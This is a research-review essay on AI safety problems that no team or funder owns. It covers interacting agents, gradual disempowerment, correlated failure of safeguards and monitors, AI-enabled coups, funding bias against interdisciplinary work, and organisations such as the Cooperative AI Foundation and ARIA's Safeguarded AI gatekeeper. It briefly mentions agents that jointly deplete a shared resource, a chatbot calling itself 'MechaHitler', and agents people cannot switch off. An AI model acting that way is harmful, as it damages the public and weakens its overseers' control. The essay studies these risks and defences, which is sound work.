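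Multi-agent risk was outside the top five for both severity and concern, even though 109 panel members claimed expertise in it, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. One expert described it more as a catalyst that makes other risks worse than as a separate risk. If others saw it that way, the ranking would understate its importance, because they would have counted some of its harm under cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities. Another expert expected people to neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, and suspected that interacting agents could be a key cause. People might come to rely on millions of agents so heavily that they couldn't switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

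The study has two limits that matter for cross-cutting problems. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that security disasters may be easier to picture on their scale than gradual social change, and the five-year horizon makes slow problems look even smaller. They also didn't ask how much work each risk already receives or how easy it would be to reduce. Their ranking therefore reflects only how severe the risks are, and a severe risk may already have thousands of people working on it.

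### Two responsible parties and no owner

The panel also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). "Responsibility" combined an actor's duty to lead, its skills and resources, and its contribution to the harm.

The panel gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and gave governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) the same for most risks. It usually gave the people AI affects, such as employees and consumers, only 2 or 3, although it considered them among the most vulnerable. It considered companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues describe these companies' responsibility as comparatively low, though elsewhere they call it moderate to high for many risks.

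A high rating from this panel mostly records an opinion about who ought to act. It gives nobody ownership, a mandate or a budget. The ratings also apply to categories, not to particular organisations. "Governance bodies" includes a parliament in one country and a standards committee in another, and each can say in good faith that the rating refers to someone else. The experts rated each kind of actor separately, so they could give two of them a 5 without deciding who does what.

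Sharing responsibility can reduce the chance that anyone acts. Suppose a regulator would act on a risk with 60% probability if it believed it was solely responsible. If it shares responsibility with a developer, and each acts with only 30% probability because it expects the other to act, the chance that at least one acts falls to 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Saeri and colleagues call the extreme case an "accountability sink", in which responsibility spread over many actors belongs to none of them.

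They add that competition could weaken both developers and governance bodies at once, which resembles a common-cause failure. It puts a developer that slows down for safety at a disadvantage, and gives it a reason to lobby governments for weaker rules.

In aviation, the public is also more vulnerable than the engineers and regulators responsible for safety. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the arrangement works because of a combination of mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public that tolerates very little risk. For AI, the equivalents are "nascent or absent".

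Responsibility is especially unclear for multi-agent risk. One expert rated infrastructure providers as highly responsible because they carry much of the traffic between agents and could require agents to identify themselves before making sensitive requests. Others may think a company that only carries traffic shouldn't be responsible for its contents. Saeri and colleagues say this disagreement depends on values and that more data won't resolve it, so somebody with authority has to decide.

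Saeri and colleagues argue that the causes of power centralisation lie in market structure and in who receives the gains, which are matters for competition policy and labour protection rather than a developer's safety team. The developer's management has more influence over those causes than the safety team does, but it may also benefit from them.

Among panellists who stated their type of employer, about 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at the companies that build the most advanced AI. The study is therefore largely evidence of what outsiders expect from developers and governments, not of what either has agreed to do.

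### One problem on five maps

Multi-agent risk looks neglected in some of these surveys and well covered in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which sorts evidence by type of harm, is another useful comparison.

| Map | What it covers | How multi-agent risk appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAPS's 2024 count | Papers from three AI companies | Few or no papers |
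| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | Public papers and posts by anyone | Six agendas with 62 listed outputs |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Opinions on importance and tractability | Among the high-ranking areas |
| Bengio and colleagues | Evidence about emerging risks | No section of its own |
| Saeri and colleagues | Opinions on severity and responsibility | One of 24 risks, outside the top five |

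A funder who read only the first survey would probably see a gap, while one who read only the second might see a busy field. Both could be right, because academics and non-profits can publish a lot on a subject that companies avoid. The figure of 62 also depends on a broad definition of the subject. Only two of the six agendas, with 24 outputs between them, are directly about several AI systems interacting. The others cover subjects such as aligning AI with the values of different communities, and the review allows the same work to appear under more than one agenda. Even the count of 24 doesn't show whether anyone can test agents from rival companies together, which developers would need to do to catch failures between those agents.

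A topic can also disappear from a report because editors changed the scope, which doesn't mean the topic is neglected or low-risk. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, so it no longer covers environmental impacts, privacy, bias or copyright as the 2025 edition did. Yet the Delphi panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with precautions.

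### Gaps that recur

The best-supported gap is in testing how AI systems interact. The 2024 count of company papers showed this gap, O'Brien and colleagues' experts ranked the subject highly, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for more of this testing. These different kinds of evidence fit what Anderson later found in developers' system cards. Funders have also noticed the gap, as the $10 million funding call in June 2026 shows.

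Experts in the Delphi study rated concentrated power as severe, and Saeri and colleagues cite the argument for gradual disempowerment when they explain why some risks persist despite precautions. But technical maps usually leave out social and political questions, so they can't show how much research exists on either risk. A funder could easily mistake this omission for a lack of research, when it may only mean that nobody has combined the technical and political maps.

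Agreement between surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, is a lead author of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, co-authored the Delphi study, and commented on the shallow review. Several other people worked on both the international report and the Delphi study. Their expertise is a good reason to include them, but if they all overlook the same problem, it will be missing from several surveys.

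Philosophical competence and the joint failure of safeguards are not among the Delphi study's 24 risks and have no agenda of their own in the shallow review. This could be because they matter less than their advocates think, or because the surveys built their categories from existing papers and frameworks, so the omissions are poor evidence either way. A better test is to start with the problem and look for people working on it, as Critch did for robustness at the level of whole institutions.

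## Why does no team or funder take these problems on?

Many people in AI safety know about these problems, yet no one owns them, partly because of how the field divides its questions. Technical researchers mostly ask whether a model does what it should, while governance researchers ask which rules should apply to which actors. A problem can remain even when both questions have reassuring answers.

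### What neither division asks

| Problem | Does this model do what it should? | Which rules should bind which actor? | What neither question covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI doing philosophy | Researchers can only grade the parts that have an answer key | A law could demand competence, but it would need a test that nobody has | What makes philosophical reasoning good, and how could anyone recognise it? |
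| Interacting agents | Each agent passes its own test | Each company answers for its own agent | What will these agents do together? |
| Gradual disempowerment | Each system obeys its user | Each company and ministry stays within the law | Do people in general still have influence? |
| Joint failure of safeguards | Each safeguard meets its target | The developer has every safeguard the rules require | Do the safeguards fail on the same cases? |

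Governance can often help once someone has identified the problem. A fine would stop the two fishing agents from emptying their lake, and regulators routinely set fines. But a regulator would only think of this fine after someone had predicted what the agents would do together, and neither company's test produced that prediction. Similarly, a law could require developers to test their safeguards in combination, but someone would first have to tell legislators that separate tests aren't enough.

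Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit in because governance work usually assumes the rule-maker wants to protect people. In the example of the state that no longer depends on taxing wages, the treasury gains from laws that weaken workers. Someone would also have to study what constrains the rule-maker.

For philosophy, the field lacks a standard for judging even one system, whereas the other three problems arise when several things act together.

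People can go beyond these questions, and some do. OpenAI considers its combined protections in internal reviews, and Forethought's researchers study how obedient AI could help a coup leader. But such work depends on someone choosing to do it, whereas a safety team will test its own model without anyone having to argue for it.

### Specialists who pass the problem on

Jan Kulveit describes a similar pattern among academics in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025). When the topic is people losing influence over the economy, economists point to the state as the safeguard. Political scientists point to culture, and so on, until the problem is passed back to the economy.

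Each answer can be reasonable by itself. Suppose the economy will serve people as long as the state does, the state will as long as the culture does, and the culture will as long as the economy does. All three statements are true if all three systems serve people, and also if none does. So three experts could each be right about their own field without knowing which is the case.

Kulveit also blames incentives, since careers and grant panels reward work that stays inside one frame. He calls his whole account subjective, and he may sometimes have mistaken honest disagreement for evasion, because he helped write the paper these specialists were reacting to. For example, an economist who says that the state can tax AI companies may have considered whether the state would still want to, and decided that it would.

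The same thing could happen between developers and governments, both of which the Delphi panel rated highly responsible for most risks. Kulveit's claim about grant panels is easier to check, because researchers have studied how funders outside AI treat work that crosses fields.

### Do funders penalise work that crosses fields?

The best-known evidence is *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), which analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to one Australian national grant scheme between 2010 and 2014. Applicants chose their project's fields from a list of 1,238 and stated what percentage of the project belonged to each. The study converted these choices into a score, using a measure biologists developed to compare species diversity between places. A project within one field scores 0, and an even split between very distant fields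 scores close to 1. Biology combined with art scores higher than biochemistry combined with genetics because the fields are further apart.

If *d* is a proposal's score, their fitted model puts its chance of funding at:

1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*d*))

About 20.5% of proposals that stayed in one field won funding, compared with 14.7% of those that mixed fields the most. At those rates, a team would need about seven applications to win a grant for the most mixed kind of project, compared with about five for a single-field one. The gap remained after accounting for the main field, the number of lead investigators and the type of university. Proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better, so collaboration itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

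Bromham and colleagues leave the cause open. Reviewers may not be equipped to judge every part of a mixed project, but the proposals may also be weaker on average. Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, tried to separate these explanations at Britain's engineering research council. They compared what helped a team win a grant with what helped it perform well afterwards, and concluded that the council was biased against structurally diverse teams. Such teams aren't necessarily interdisciplinary, so this supports the first explanation only indirectly. *Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* reports that interdisciplinary applications to the European Research Council had a lower success rate in each of the first four years of two large schemes.

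A later study of a different European funder found that mixing fields had a negligible effect on a proposal's evaluation. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, examined 1,928 proposals to COST, which pays for international research networks, and found no sign of "turf wars" between disciplines.

The difference may come from how COST chooses its reviewers. Seeber (2022), in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, explains that at most funders a project combining physics and chemistry must go to one panel or the other, where it competes with pure physics or pure chemistry. COST puts all proposals in one pool and matches reviewers to the research areas each proposal names, up to five. There is some reason to blame panels. After observing grant panels extensively, Oxley (2025) reports in *Partial and particularistic*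 that reviewers tend to judge only part of a mixed proposal and to favour approaches close to their own, and that panel discussion may reinforce this. But nobody compared COST with and without panels, and Seeber says the exact mechanism is uncertain. It may also be easier for a mixed project to win money for a network than for an experiment.

Evidence about interdisciplinary researchers' careers looks contradictory at first. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, studied 44,419 British grants. They matched 709 researchers funded by at least two of the country's research councils with 709 similar researchers funded by only one. The first group later won more and larger grants. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, followed 154,021 people with biomedical doctorates and found that half of the most interdisciplinary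 1% stopped publishing within about eight years. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop.

Both could easily be right. Everyone in the British study had already won grants, so it left out people who gave up early, and Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals. An interdisciplinary career may go well for those who survive the beginning of it. (Some of the biomedical researchers who stopped publishing may simply have moved to good jobs in industry.)

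How authors present interdisciplinary work seems to matter too. *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) describes a study of 128,950 papers submitted to 62 journals. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of a paper's references was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the variety of fields in its title and abstract was associated with a 1.2 point lower chance. The penalty for mixed topics was smaller when the references were also varied or the journal described itself as interdisciplinary.

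These studies partly support Kulveit's suspicion about grant panels. A fall from 20.5% to 14.7% is a serious disadvantage, but it can't explain why hardly anyone works on a problem. Shorter careers might help explain it, since they leave fewer experienced people to apply for grants or train students.

It's also unclear how well the findings apply to AI safety, where some of the money comes from companies and private foundations that may not use disciplinary panels. If the Australian penalty did apply, it would vary across the four problems. It would be larger for gradual disempowerment, which needs economists, political scientists and people who understand AI, than for testing safeguards together, which mostly combines neighbouring parts of computer science.

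### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai offers an explanation that has little to do with disciplines. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), he starts from the distinction between legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can see, and illegible ones, which they can't. It is really a matter of degree, which he simplifies to two kinds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

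1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while they can see that an important safety problem is unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it despite unsolved problems that they can't see.
3. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones.
4. Some of the obscure problems could lead to an existential catastrophe.

He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing such a catastrophe. He considers it better to work on obscure problems, and best to make them legible, because leaders would then wait for a solution. He adds that problems obscure to leaders tend to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and therefore neglected.

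Suppose the visible problems will take six years to solve and an obscure one will take ten. If leaders deploy as soon as the visible problems look solved, they will be four years too early. If extra researchers helped solve the visible problems in four years, leaders would deploy six years too early. But if those researchers made the obscure problem visible instead, leaders would wait the full ten years.

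This argument depends on its first premise. Suppose competition forces deployment after five years, regardless of which problems have been solved. Extra work on visible problems then doesn't reduce the time available before deployment, and the system is safer because those problems are solved a year before it is deployed.

Several commenters on Dai's post doubted the premise for this reason. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" in a widely reported episode. Others thought competitive pressure would lead companies to deploy even a system with a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophe.

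Dai replied to a similar objection that his argument still works if it refers only to the safety problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". That is a reasonable fix, but the argument then covers much less. One example he gives of such a problem, for most AI companies, is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Many visible problems probably don't delay a release. One commenter illustrated this with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. Carlsmith was going to work on the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to hold back a model because that document was poor, so improving it would make the model safer without speeding up its release.

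Companies sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its model for long tasks. So the first premise is true of some problems at some companies, and a researcher would have to judge each case separately.

Another objection is that people may need to solve visible problems before they can solve obscure ones. In the version Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, aligning today's models is a fairly legible problem that may teach researchers what they need to align systems people can no longer judge, which is a less legible problem. That would justify work on training models from human feedback even if it also brought deployment forward. Dai questions how much the harder problem depends on the easier one, and how promising the existing approaches to it are. He would also ask Christiano whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

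The prerequisite objection is stronger for some cross-cutting problems than for others. Nobody can test whether three safeguards fail together until all three exist, so ordinary work on each is necessary. Better training from human feedback is much less obviously useful for deciding between total and average welfare.

A third commenter distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. The commenter thought the natural reply was to fix the bad response. Dai answered that the case against making AI more capable has the same form, because a more capable system only does harm if people deploy it too early or fail to secure it. This is a problem for anyone who accepts one argument and rejects the other, but it isn't a reason to accept either. The commenter still thought that building something dangerous was a more direct way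 to cause harm.

Another reason for neglect, which doesn't depend on when companies deploy, is that work on these problems can be hard to judge. In the discussion, a commenter who works on obscure problems asked how to tell who is making something worthwhile understandable and who is wasting their time. A conscientious funder has the same difficulty. It can check whether a new monitor catches more attacks than the old one, but it may have no way to compare two essays on metaphilosophy. Funding the monitor is then a reasonable use of limited money, even if the essays concern a more important problem.

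Legibility probably explains much of the neglect of philosophy, but less of the neglect of the other problems. As another commenter observed, people in the field already disagree about how obvious gradual disempowerment is. Obscurity is no longer a good explanation for the neglect of interacting agents. Anyone who reads the news can understand the attack on Hugging Face, yet the problem still has no owner when the agents belong to several companies. Making a problem legible can attract attention and money, but it doesn't determine who has to deal with it.

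### The case for keeping the division

Perhaps the field should mostly stay as it is. Specialists share methods and vocabulary, so they can check each other's work and build on it quickly. Mixed teams first need time to develop a common language, and Bromham and colleagues note that these teams may produce fewer of the results that research assessments count.

Sun and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In a separate comparison of 958 matched pairs, British researchers funded by more than one council published about as many papers as specialists but received fewer citations. The study counted citations for only five years, and work that spans fields may take longer to gain recognition. Citations are also a poor measure of whether the work solved anyone's problem. Berkes and colleagues, however, found that papers drawing on several fields were less likely to fall in the bottom quarter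 for citations.

Berkes and colleagues found that biomedical research has become more interdisciplinary mainly because researchers who started within one discipline broadened their work later in their careers. That suggests it is safer for new researchers to start in one discipline and broaden later than to start between fields. Setting money aside for interdisciplinary work doesn't guarantee it, because the funded projects' results often stay within one discipline.

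Any way of dividing a field also leaves some problems on the borders between branches, and adding a branch to take them on creates new borders. The seven branches of AI safety described at the start of the report have 21 possible borders between pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2). An eighth branch, such as a team for interacting agents, would make 28. The new team would have to agree with security staff on who watches the messages between agents, and with alignment researchers on who trains agents to distrust bad instructions. Most of these borders would never cause trouble, but a field that created a team for every gap would spend much of its time handing work from one team to another.

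This is a good reason not to reorganise the field around cross-cutting problems, and to let specialists handle the parts they can see from their own field. A security engineer who finds an open internet connection during a test, for example, doesn't need a new institute to deal with it. The argument is weaker when every specialist's own test finds no problem, as can happen with the fishing agents or with three safeguards that share a weakness.

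## Does founding a dedicated organisation help?

If existing teams each leave a problem to the others, someone can found an organisation to work on it. The best-documented example is the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the charity that published Anderson's review of incidents involving groups of agents. CAIF supports research on how AI systems cooperate with each other and with people, and has written frankly about its own mistakes.

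### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation began in May 2021 with an announcement in the journal *Nature* and a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a philanthropic funder now called Macroscopic Ventures. Its planned trustees included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists its legal objectives as advancing AI research and education, particularly on cooperation, and protecting the public by promoting safe AI.

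This is a broad mandate for a handful of people, as figures from the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* and OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation* show:

| Year | Income | Spending | Grants to institutions | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | £2.42m | £0.09m | £0 | 3 |
| 2023 | £1.97m | £2.35m | £1.80m | 5 |
| 2024 | £2.37m | £1.73m | £0.75m | 6 |

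The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that develops game theory for AI agents. The foundation says another grant paid for an initial postdoctoral researcher in a new Oxford group that studies learning among several agents. It also gave $500,000 to a Stanford project that combined psychology with computer science to study how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. Review panels organised by discipline may penalise a project like that, so a funder organised around the problem has an advantage.

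The foundation also brings people into the field. In 2024 it taught 46 people at a summer school and chose 16 PhD fellows, eight with full funding, from 150 applicants. It ran a contest in which 197 participants tried to build language-model agents that cooperate well. Its staff led the report by Hammond and colleagues on multi-agent risks, and it helped launch the joint funding call of June 2026.

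Until recently, a managing director and a research director ran the Cooperative AI Foundation together. In *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, Fernández Ashman (2026) announced on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker would become its first chief executive in October. She comes from the UK AI Security Institute, where she worked on strategy while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. In its job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, the foundation said that AI agents were entering society much sooner than expected and that even its understanding of "what cooperative AI means" might need to change.

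### A year of unspent money

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation received just over 350 grant applications and funded three, all subject to conditions or revisions. The three grants totalled about £660,000, less than half of what the foundation had budgeted. In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, the foundation blames poor communication, since a large majority of the proposals were outside its scope.

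Choosing the three took a lot of time from both the applicants and the foundation's senior researchers. If each applicant spent 20 hours on a proposal, together they spent about 7,000 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Although the foundation was set up to take responsibility for a neglected subject, it left its main spending decisions largely to outside experts, who had other priorities and weren't the same people each round. It concluded that there was "a lack of direct accountability" for the decisions.

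For 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed specific research areas, asked for short proposals first and moved the final recommendations to its own staff. By July 2025 it had published details of five more grants and made another four. This looks like an improvement, though some of the five may have been 2024 proposals it had sent back for revision.

The unspent budget also shows that money wasn't the only thing the field lacked. Too few researchers had good proposals, and a funder can fix that only slowly, by training people. This shortage makes the summer school and the fellowships look more important.

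### What would have happened anyway?

The foundation asks whether the work in each proposal would probably happen without its support, but that question is harder to answer about the foundation itself.

Researchers had already organised a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020. The spread of language-model agents would surely have drawn more people to the subject anyway. Macroscopic could also have funded researchers directly, and sometimes did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* reports that the Carnegie Mellon laboratory got another $3 million from Macroscopic, six times what it got from the foundation. The foundation therefore contributes mostly by choosing projects well and doing work that grants alone don't produce.

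The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks is probably the best example of such work. It took staff a long time, it covers several disciplines, and few academics would have had a reason to write it. Another example is the foundation's work on the European Union's code of practice. It joined the drafting groups on identifying and reducing risks, and the foundation says later drafts adopted most of its additions about multi-agent risk. Probably no one else would have pressed the point as persistently. But multi-agent risk isn't one of the four risks that the final code specifies, so the effect on developers may be small.

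GovSim, a benchmark in which language models had to share a fishing lake, is a less certain case. The foundation supports work at the University of Washington that includes GovSim, but that grant began in 2024, the year the benchmark appeared, so some of the research may well have come before the funding.

Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, acknowledges that the foundation's work typically takes years to have measurable effects, so the report mainly covers activities and the reasons for them. In one early result, 74% of attendees at the 2024 summer school said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. However, people who apply to a summer school are already interested, and their motivation may not last.

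Tracking the applicants the foundation nearly funded would be a better test than counting participants, though a rough one with so few grants. The foundation says that several applicants with promising proposals never reapplied after it rejected them with encouragement. Its grants probably matter less than they seem to if those applicants did the research with other money, and more if they dropped the subject.

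The evidence from AI developers is discouraging. Five years after the foundation began, Anderson found hardly any tests of groups of agents in developers' system cards. The foundation has helped create a research field, but that field has not yet changed how most companies test their models. Nobody can know whether the cards would have contained even fewer such tests without the foundation.

### Forethought, Prague and Eleos

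Forethought works on a much wider subject, the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar launched it publicly in 2025. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) budgeted $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts in 2026, or $5.1 million for 16.

Forethought produced the work on AI-enabled coups and the list of challenges besides AI takeover. It says that it advises staff at leading AI companies, and that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours named its research as a main influence on a new ranking of problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second. This gives Forethought real influence on where people choose to work, but Forethought's MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so its approval isn't independent evidence that the research is good.

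Some of this research might have happened elsewhere. Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who helped write the report on coups, had worked in a research team at Open Philanthropy. In a discussion of its launch, Forethought said that Open Philanthropy had apparently merged that team into another. A new organisation can continue a line of work after the team behind it is reorganised, which is useful even if the organisation doesn't start anything new.

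The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Jan Kulveit launched in 2022, is part of Charles University in Prague. It studies systems made up of many people and AIs, and its best-known work is *Gradual Disempowerment*, written with researchers elsewhere. The paper gave critics and modellers a specific argument to respond to. Evidently, a small academic group can draw attention to a problem even if it lacks the data to measure it.

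Eleos AI Research, a non-profit launched in 2024, studies whether AI systems could have welfare and how people should treat them if they do. It assessed Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released the model in 2025, and Anthropic published findings from that work. This gave an outside group some influence on a question where a developer has a conflict of interest. But Eleos needed Anthropic's invitation, and other developers don't have to offer one.

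### Closures and changes of direction

An organisation can also close or lose interest in the problem it was founded to solve. EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* records that MacAskill's Forethought Foundation, which started in 2018 and studied the long-term future, shut down in 2024, but it gives no reason. The later Forethought is a separate organisation.

The reasons are clearer for the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks and AI at the University of Oxford from 2005. Its research was widely influential, but the university's Faculty of Philosophy controlled whether it could employ anyone. The faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, then decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024 and blamed growing administrative obstacles.

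The Machine Intelligence Research Institute survived by changing its mandate. Its leaders came to think technical alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so in 2024 they prioritised persuading the public and policymakers to stop the development of superintelligence. Its agent foundations researchers left, a serious loss for a subject that Critch thought relied heavily on the institute. When a field depends heavily on one organisation, a reasonable change in that organisation's strategy can leave the problem without its main owner.

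### Organisations that start other organisations

Incubators try to make founding easier, and some choose a problem before they look for founders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, created the Future of Life Foundation to look for gaps, recruit people to fill them and support the resulting organisations. The foundation aimed to help start three to five organisations a year, and one of the first was the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. In 2025 the foundation also ran a fellowship for people building AI tools to improve human reasoning, a subject that no established branch of AI safety clearly covers.

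Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety research organisations, starts more with the founders. It selects people who want to start an organisation, helps them find co-founders and introduces them to funders. This should produce organisations whose leaders care about their subject, but it can't easily fill a gap that no applicant has noticed. A problem that is difficult to explain to funders, such as AI's philosophical competence, is also likely to be neglected if founders need to raise money within months.

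An incubator's contribution to cross-cutting problems is better measured by how many of its organisations are still working on a neglected problem several years later than by how many it starts. Ten new groups in areas that were already attracting people do less for these problems than one group working on how safeguards fail together. Both incubators are still too young to be judged by how many of their organisations keep working on neglected problems.

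### Money, measurement and power

The Cooperative AI Foundation's most obvious weakness is its dependence on one funder. Grants made up over 99% of its income in 2024, and nearly all of that grant money came from a $3.0 million payment by Macroscopic. One of the foundation's five current trustees works for Macroscopic. At the end of 2024, the foundation had enough reserves to cover about 19 months of spending at that year's rate if Macroscopic stopped funding it.

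The foundation can reply that the $3.0 million was part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, which lets it plan further ahead than most small charities can. It has also made finding other funders part of the new chief executive's job. Forethought has responded to a similar worry, that other funders would already support it if it were any good. It says that two large grantmakers, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, have evaluated and endorsed it and are recommending it to donors.

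A young organisation also has to show funders results, which can push it towards work that is easy to measure. In 2025 the foundation, which had made early grants for theory, gave highest priority to evaluating AI systems' ability and tendency to cooperate. This measurable work also seems important, because surveys of the field suggest that better tests of interacting agents are badly needed. The foundation says it tries to leave room for curiosity and luck in deciding what to fund.

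The foundation's lack of authority is harder to fix. It can't make two rival companies put their agents in the same test, or stop either from releasing an agent that fails. It tries to gain influence through people instead. Amodei remained a trustee until March 2025, and two of the five current trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at Google DeepMind. These connections probably help its research reach developers. They could also make the foundation reluctant to criticise those companies publicly, although Anderson's review discusses failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in detail, which is some evidence against that.

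British law requires the foundation to account for its money and pursue its charitable objectives, but doesn't make it answerable if agents from several companies cause a disaster that nobody tested for. The foundation has a mandate, staff and money, but it is responsible more for developing the research field than for solving the problem.

A new organisation also excludes some work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person. The foundation is also much less likely to rate a project highly if all the agents share a goal, because it thinks the worst failures come from conflicting goals. The two simulated drivers who kept blocking an emergency vehicle shared a goal, so research on them would now be at a disadvantage. The foundation has a persuasive defence, which is that most of the proposals it received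 in 2024, when it kept its scope as wide as possible, were irrelevant. It still invites strong proposals on unlisted topics and plans to revise its priorities in 2027.

Forethought has a much looser scope and says it wants to tackle the most important questions it can find. That makes it less likely to exclude a problem by definition, but it also means nobody can hold it to any particular problem. Its researchers could sensibly drop their work on coups or digital minds next year if something else looked more urgent.

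### A named owner inside an existing body

The alternative is to give the job to a named person or team inside an organisation that already has authority or access. Anthropic did this in 2024 when it hired Kyle Fish, who had helped found Eleos, to work on the welfare of AI models. An employee can study unreleased models and talk directly to the people who train them, but the employer can end the work. OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to align superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of its leaders left the following May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. A government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute is more independent of developers and can answer to ministers, though a new government could change its priorities. A university can protect unpopular research, but Oxford's treatment of the Future of Humanity Institute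 shows that it may not. A person or team inside an AI company is probably the better choice for testing the company's agents together or checking whether its safeguards share a weakness, because both need constant access to its systems. An outside organisation, preferably one with several funders, is safer for work on concentrated power and digital minds, where the company may not welcome the findings.

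## Can programme managers and focused research organisations fill the gaps?

The Cooperative AI Foundation underspent in 2024 because it waited for researchers to send good proposals, and few did. A funder can instead decide what it wants built and pay people to build the parts. The best-known agency that works this way is DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, which began in 1958 as ARPA.

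### The DARPA model

DARPA hires programme managers for a few years at a time. Each one picks a technical goal, gets a budget for it and works out which pieces are missing. The manager then commissions each piece from whichever university or company can make it, sets milestones, and stops or redirects teams as results come in.

One DARPA programme, HACMS, used formal verification to protect vehicles from hackers. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a written specification. As Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter.

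This way of working suits projects that no single discipline would propose. Suppose a goal needs four parts from four disciplines, and each part goes to its own grant panel with a 20% success rate. The chance that all four win in the same round is 0.16% (0.2⁴), or about 1 in 600. Even if every panel decided sensibly, the goal could remain out of reach, because three parts may be of little use without the fourth. A programme manager can avoid this by funding either all four parts or none of them.

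*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) attributes the model's character to flexible administration and to programme directors' authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. Azoulay and colleagues think it suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies that could improve fast, in fields where the existing innovation system works badly. Work on groups of AI agents fits that description fairly well. But their argument is mainly about where to use the model, so funders can't use it to judge how much better the model performs than ordinary grants. Arati Prabhakar, whom the Institute for Progress cites in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022), gives much of the credit to empowered programme managers, though as a former DARPA director she is both well placed to know and hardly neutral.

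### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) borrowed much of this model. Its programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was its first director. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, the process would go roughly like this:

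1. Engineers, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They write a specification, such as a limit on how much the AI may raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing.
3. An AI system produces a controller and a certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification in that model.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one is much easier and doesn't require trusting the AI that found it. A gatekeeper should therefore fail for different reasons than a monitor built from the same family of models as the system it monitors, so the gatekeeper is a useful extra layer of defence. But its guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If engineers forget to account for ice bringing down power lines, for example, the grid could still fail in winter despite a valid proof.

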